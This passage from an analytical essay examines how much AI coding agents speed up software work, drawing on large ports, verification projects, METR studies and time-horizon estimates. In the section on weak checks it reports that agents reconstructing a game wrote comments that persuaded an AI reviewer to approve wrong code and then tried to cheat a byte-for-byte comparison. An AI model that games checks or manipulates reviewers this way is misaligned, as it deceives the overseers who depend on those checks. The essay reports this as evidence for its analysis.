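The usual benchmark for unaided effort is seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). This figure is firmer than Sumner's or Toub's estimate because it records real work, but the job was very different. The seL4 team proved that the code meets its full specification. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on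 any input up to a set size. A library could meet that standard and still return wrong answers, or fail on a larger input.

Multiplying 123 libraries by 20 years would therefore be meaningless. A fair speed factor would need an expert's estimate for these particular properties and the human hours spent choosing and stating them. People still have to check that the stated properties are the right ones, because a proof checker can't check that.

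### When the check is weak

All three projects defined success by either an existing program with tests or a formal statement, rather than by a reviewer's opinion. Agents can check their own attempts against these, which lets them run for days and keeps the human checking time in the net-gain condition small.

Maurice Heumann used agents to reconstruct the source code of the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* from the finished program. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* reports that the first month's code was readable but wrong, with some logic missing and some invented. An AI reviewer had approved it, partly because comments from the agents that wrote the code persuaded it to accept their changes. Heumann then added a script that compared each rebuilt function with the original, byte for byte. The agents initially tried to cheat this check too,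 but after three months 83% of the functions matched. Trying to rescue the first month's code took longer than starting again would have.

Anthropic rewrote its API, the service through which customers' programs use Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, but validation took months, according to menow.fr's *Claude a aidé Anthropic à réécrire son API*. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the engineers ran the model once and replayed its output through the new code to compare the two versions' processing around the model. In April the new version passed about 98% of its tests but matched the old one on only about a quarter of the traffic compared.

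The engineers also found more than 100 checks that had become weaker when the tests moved to the new version. Bun avoided this risk because its tests didn't need translating. In this case, calculating the speed factor from the first week instead of the whole project would inflate it many times over.

Agents can also help build large systems that aren't translations, but estimating the effort without agents is even harder for these. Seven Anthropic engineers spent five months building Scion, which stores and tracks the company's code, along with a code review tool and several related systems. They also moved the whole company onto the new systems. Second Thoughts' *Anthropic’s Scion* compares this with a similar project at Google that took a larger team more than four years, which implies that Scion took about a tenth of the calendar time. The comparison is rough because Google's project faced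 harder problems but did not include code review.

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes three engineers who started with no human-written code and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months, producing about a million lines. These counts don't give a speedup without an estimate of how long the same product would have taken by hand.

### Why the successes give no average

Cursor's experiment with building a web browser shows that the volume of code can be misleading. Buntz (2026) reports in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* that Cursor's chief operating officer said on stage that its agents had produced about 1.3 million lines in six days. That is more than twice as many lines per day as the Bun port. The browser could display Google's home page, but it had many bugs and borrowed parts of Servo, an existing browser engine. Gregory Terzian, a Servo maintainer, said the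 design could never support a real web engine.

There is a severe selection effect in the published projects, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. Cursor had a reason to publicize the browser because running so many agents together was interesting in itself, but a company whose agents spent a month failing to port its payroll system would have little reason to write about it. Anthropic, GitHub, OpenAI and Cursor also sell coding agents, and their engineers can get unusually early or generous access to the best models.

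Estimates of how long the work would have taken without AI come mostly from people who already knew how well the project had gone. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect even on tasks they had just finished, so an estimate for a year of work that nobody did deserves more doubt. These estimates could be too high or too low. Large software projects often overrun, so a port by hand might have taken longer than Sumner or Toub supposed.

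A speed factor is also a poor measure of the work's value. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative to the port was to keep fixing bugs one at a time, since the team would never have stopped other work for a year. The rewrite was worth doing in 11 days for $165,000 but not in three engineer-years, so the port did not save Bun time that it would otherwise have spent.

A 100-fold speedup on some jobs can still produce only a small gain overall. If ports and similar work made up 10% of a team's hours, and agents did that work 100 times as fast while the rest went at the same pace, the team would finish its usual work only 1.11 times as fast. The projects are good evidence that agents can bring very large gains on big jobs whose results can be checked reliably. Estimating an average gain would also require knowing the share of such jobs in ordinary work, the gains on everything else, and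 the number of failures.

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's developers were coding twice as fast, because the pace of AI progress also depends on computing power and research ideas.

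## Why measurements go out of date

The faster models improve, the sooner a measurement of their effect on developers stops applying to current tools. The table shows the time between the end of each study's data and its publication. People can disagree about which model was best at a given time, so the sixth column lists widely available models that were at or near the top for coding.

| Study | Tool | Model | Data window | Published | Leading coding model then | Lag |
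| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot completion | Codex (2021 model) | May–June 2022 | February 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 8 months |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot completion | Codex, updated February 2023 | September 2022 to 2023 | September 2024 (first draft) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | At least 8 months |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | Mostly Cursor | Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | About 1 month |
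| Daniotti et al. | Any AI tool | Not recorded | 2019–2024 | January 2026 (journal version) | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | About 13 months |
| Becker and colleagues, second trial | Agents such as Claude Code and Codex | Various | August to late 2025 | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 months |
| Demirer and colleagues, completion | Copilot completion | Codex (2021 model) | June 2022 to February 2023 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Almost 40 months |
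| Demirer and colleagues, agents | Claude Code, Codex, Copilot | Various, including Claude Opus 4 to 4.5 | February 2025 to February 2026 | May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Almost 4 months |

Even measurements published quickly can be out of date. Becker and colleagues reported the slowdown about a month after their first trial ended, but Claude Opus 4 had come out during the trial, on 22 May 2025. Platformer later asked how much the numbers would have changed if the developers had used Claude Opus 4.5. By contrast, the lag of almost 40 months in Demirer and colleagues' study was deliberate, because they wanted data from before chatbots became common.

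### What changes after a measurement

A product can keep its name while the model behind it changes. According to Demirer and colleagues, Copilot's model was first updated in February 2023, then had a much larger update, to GPT-4, that November. Cui and colleagues' preferred estimate of 26% gives extra weight to weeks such as those in March 2023, after the first update, so it doesn't purely reflect the original Codex model. OpenAI's Codex agent moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2 between August and December 2025. GitHub did not publish model versions for Copilot's autonomous agent during the study, so outsiders can't tell which model produced its 42% gain.

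Developers also hand over larger tasks as the tools improve. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual users gave Codex. In December 2025, 35.4% of active users sent at least one task estimated at an hour or more, and 2.1% sent at least one estimated at eight hours or more. By May 2026, these shares had risen to 70.2% and 25.6%.

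This measure depends on each user's largest task of the month, so it would rise even if people only sent more requests of the same kind. But more requests alone can't easily explain both increases. If every request had the same chance of being a long one, users would have needed to send about 2.8 times as many to produce the first increase and 14 times as many to produce the second. The figures come from OpenAI's own researchers and don't show whether Codex finished the tasks, but they suggest that a trial of one-hour jobs would represent a shrinking share of what people use agents for.

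The people using a tool change too. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, early adopters of AI had already been completing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues. An early estimate for a tool may therefore describe unusually productive people, and the average gain could change later even if the tool stayed the same.

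Some of the delay comes from the method. Demirer and colleagues rely on data from weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, so the newest users in most of their preferred agent estimates had adopted their tool more than eight months before the paper came out.

### The rise after Opus 4.5

The best direct evidence that a new model changes the measured gain comes from a small part of Demirer and colleagues' study. In the full sample, the gain from interactive agents was larger in weeks 21 to 30 after adoption than in weeks 11 to 20, either because users had improved or because the models had. To help separate these explanations, the researchers looked only at people who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. Because these people all started at about the same time, the researchers could match each week since adoption to a calendar date and compare it with the dates of new models.

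Early adopters of Claude Code started using it in mid-2025, around its general release on 22 May, the day Opus 4 came out. Their gain in commits fell from its initial peak and levelled off under Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Copilot's first subscribers in 2022 used the same model throughout, and their gain never rose again after the initial burst. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the later growth in gains from interactive agents came more from better models than from practice.

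The rise after Opus 4.5 appears in at most about six weeks of data, because people who adopted Claude Code in late May or early June reached week 30 between mid-December and early January. The chart also marks only Opus releases, so it leaves out Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released alongside version 2.0 of Claude Code in September 2025. That release came during the level stretch and was not followed by a sharp rise in the gain. A better model may bring little extra output until it can handle a new class of work, or something else may have contributed to the rise that winter.

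In *November Inflection*, Fowler (2026) describes November 2025 as an important point in AI-assisted programming and late 2025 as the end of almost four decades of writing code by hand. This is one person's account, but it matches the timing in the data.

Suproteem Sarkar, who had studied Cursor's change of default, and Luke Melas-Kyriazi examined how developers at 500 companies used Cursor from July 2025 to March 2026, rather than how much they produced. Melas-Kyriazi's summary on Cursor's site, *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, reports that weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Messages about complex tasks rose by 68% and those about simple tasks by 22%. Developers first did more work of the same difficulty, and began using the better models for harder tasks only after four to six weeks.

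Demirer and colleagues say the 44% increase followed the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the figure covers the whole study, including the months before either model existed. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the study's last six weeks, which began at least seven weeks after Opus 4.5 came out. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, may explain part of that growth. More messages don't necessarily mean more finished work, since a developer who has to correct an agent five times sends more messages than one who gets a good answer at once.

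### Learning by users

Learning could still be a factor, despite the contrast with Copilot. Accepting or rejecting a suggested line takes little skill, so Copilot's curve might be flat just because its users had less to learn. With agents, people may need months to learn how to divide up work, write good instructions and spot bad results.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* provides the strongest evidence for learning. Developers at the company completed about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and the gain kept growing. After three months they were producing 1.51 times as many as before, after six months 1.55 times and after nine months 1.99 times. The researchers related the growth to each developer's accumulated use. In their preferred model, which compares developers within the same calendar month, a developer's output changes by a factor of

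$$e^{0.11} \times (1 + L)^{0.025}$$

where *L* is the number of lines AI had written for that developer by the end of the previous month. The paper's main estimate, a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use, corresponds to roughly 50,000 lines.

Because everyone could use the same models in a given month, the positive exponent suggests that practice played some part. But people who produce more also accumulate more AI-written lines, and a better model probably helps its heaviest users most. Either could make experience look more valuable than it is.

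Accumulated use also can't easily explain the jump from 1.55 to 1.99 between the sixth and ninth months. Even with the larger exponent of 0.041 from the paper's less strict model, accumulated lines would have to grow more than 400-fold in three months to produce this jump. The company's records of AI use start in February 2025, so no one could reach their ninth month before November 2025, when Opus 4.5 arrived.

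The researchers tried to estimate a separate effect for each new model but couldn't. When they added an invented release in August 2025 as a check, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The company's logs also don't record which model each developer used. The size of the overall gain is uncertain too. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only about 14% to 18%, and neither estimate is significant at the 5% level.

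*Evolving with AI* (2026), another study of change over time, found that the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month for AI users and 75 a month for non-users. This result also doesn't separate the effect of practice from the effect of better tools, and typing is a poor measure of output when an agent writes the code.

Practice probably explains some of the growth in gains. But the gain for Claude Code's early users stayed level for months and then rose within weeks of a new model, which is unlikely to be the result of practice alone. The delay before Cursor users took on harder tasks suggests that practice and better models also work together, since people need time to find out what a new model can do.

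### Findings that have lasted

The size of the gain has changed the most. METR measured a slowdown in early 2025 but a small, uncertain speedup by the end of that year. Findings about who benefits have also changed. Cui and colleagues saw larger gains among junior developers, though the difference could have been chance, while Daniotti et al. found gains only among experienced ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* found gains at one company of 27% for ordinary engineers, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the level above senior, with no significant difference between the groups.

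The finding of attenuation, that gains shrink between writing code and finishing work, has held up better. Demirer and colleagues found it with the completion tool of 2022 and again with the interactive agents of 2025. Using different data, Chen and Stratton found that firms produced more code after adopting agents, but the number of completed issues did not rise significantly.

Less active developers also had larger percentage gains with all three kinds of tool in Demirer and colleagues' study. The new company data are consistent with this. Managers, many of whom had previously written little code, had the largest gain, about 86%. Low starting totals probably explain part of this pattern.

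Gains may also remain smaller in older code. Adoption raised pull requests by 44% in the company's repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The slowdown METR measured a year earlier was also in large, mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause of the difference.

### The models of autumn 2026

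Most of the published data end by spring 2026. Demirer and colleagues' agent estimates mostly end in February, Chen and Stratton's data in March, and the company data in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* in April. None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, which Cursor (2026) lists in its November comparison of coding models. METR had access to newer evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

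METR's "time horizon" is a rough measure of model progress. It is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test.

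Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot. Extrapolating that pace from February, the time horizon in November would be about 57 hours, nearly five times as long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

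Working habits also changed. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share of Cursor developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to about 40% in a month, around the release of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Earlier measurements of the time spent checking AI code may no longer apply to these developers.

Multiplying an old uplift figure by the growth in the time horizon would still be a mistake, because equal multiples of the horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rises steeply after that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

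Improvements in a model also save less additional time once checking takes up most of the task. In the earlier example of a 60-minute task, an agent that failed half the time cut the average to 50 minutes. A perfect model would cut it to 20, the time needed for prompting and checking, and any further savings would require the developer to spend less time on those. Until that limit is reached, a moderate improvement in reliability can greatly increase the time saved.

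Benchmarks also favor work that a computer can grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate, so it doesn't contradict the usual horizon, which uses 50%, but 80% is closer to the reliability a developer would need before leaving an agent unsupervised.

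Even a clear gain in a model's ability may not save money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5%. METR estimates that the same improvement would take about $3,750 of human labor, while each AI run had a budget of up to $10,000.

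Uplift also depends on whether people reorganise their work around the tools. At some point during one week of June 2026, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents at once, but about two-thirds of users at other organisations never ran more than one at a time. Johnston and colleagues argue that such differences show that adoption depends on factors beyond the model, such as access to a firm's files, workers' skills and the capacity to review results. OpenAI's staff also have unlimited use and early knowledge of its products, so other firms may not get the same gains just by copying their habits.
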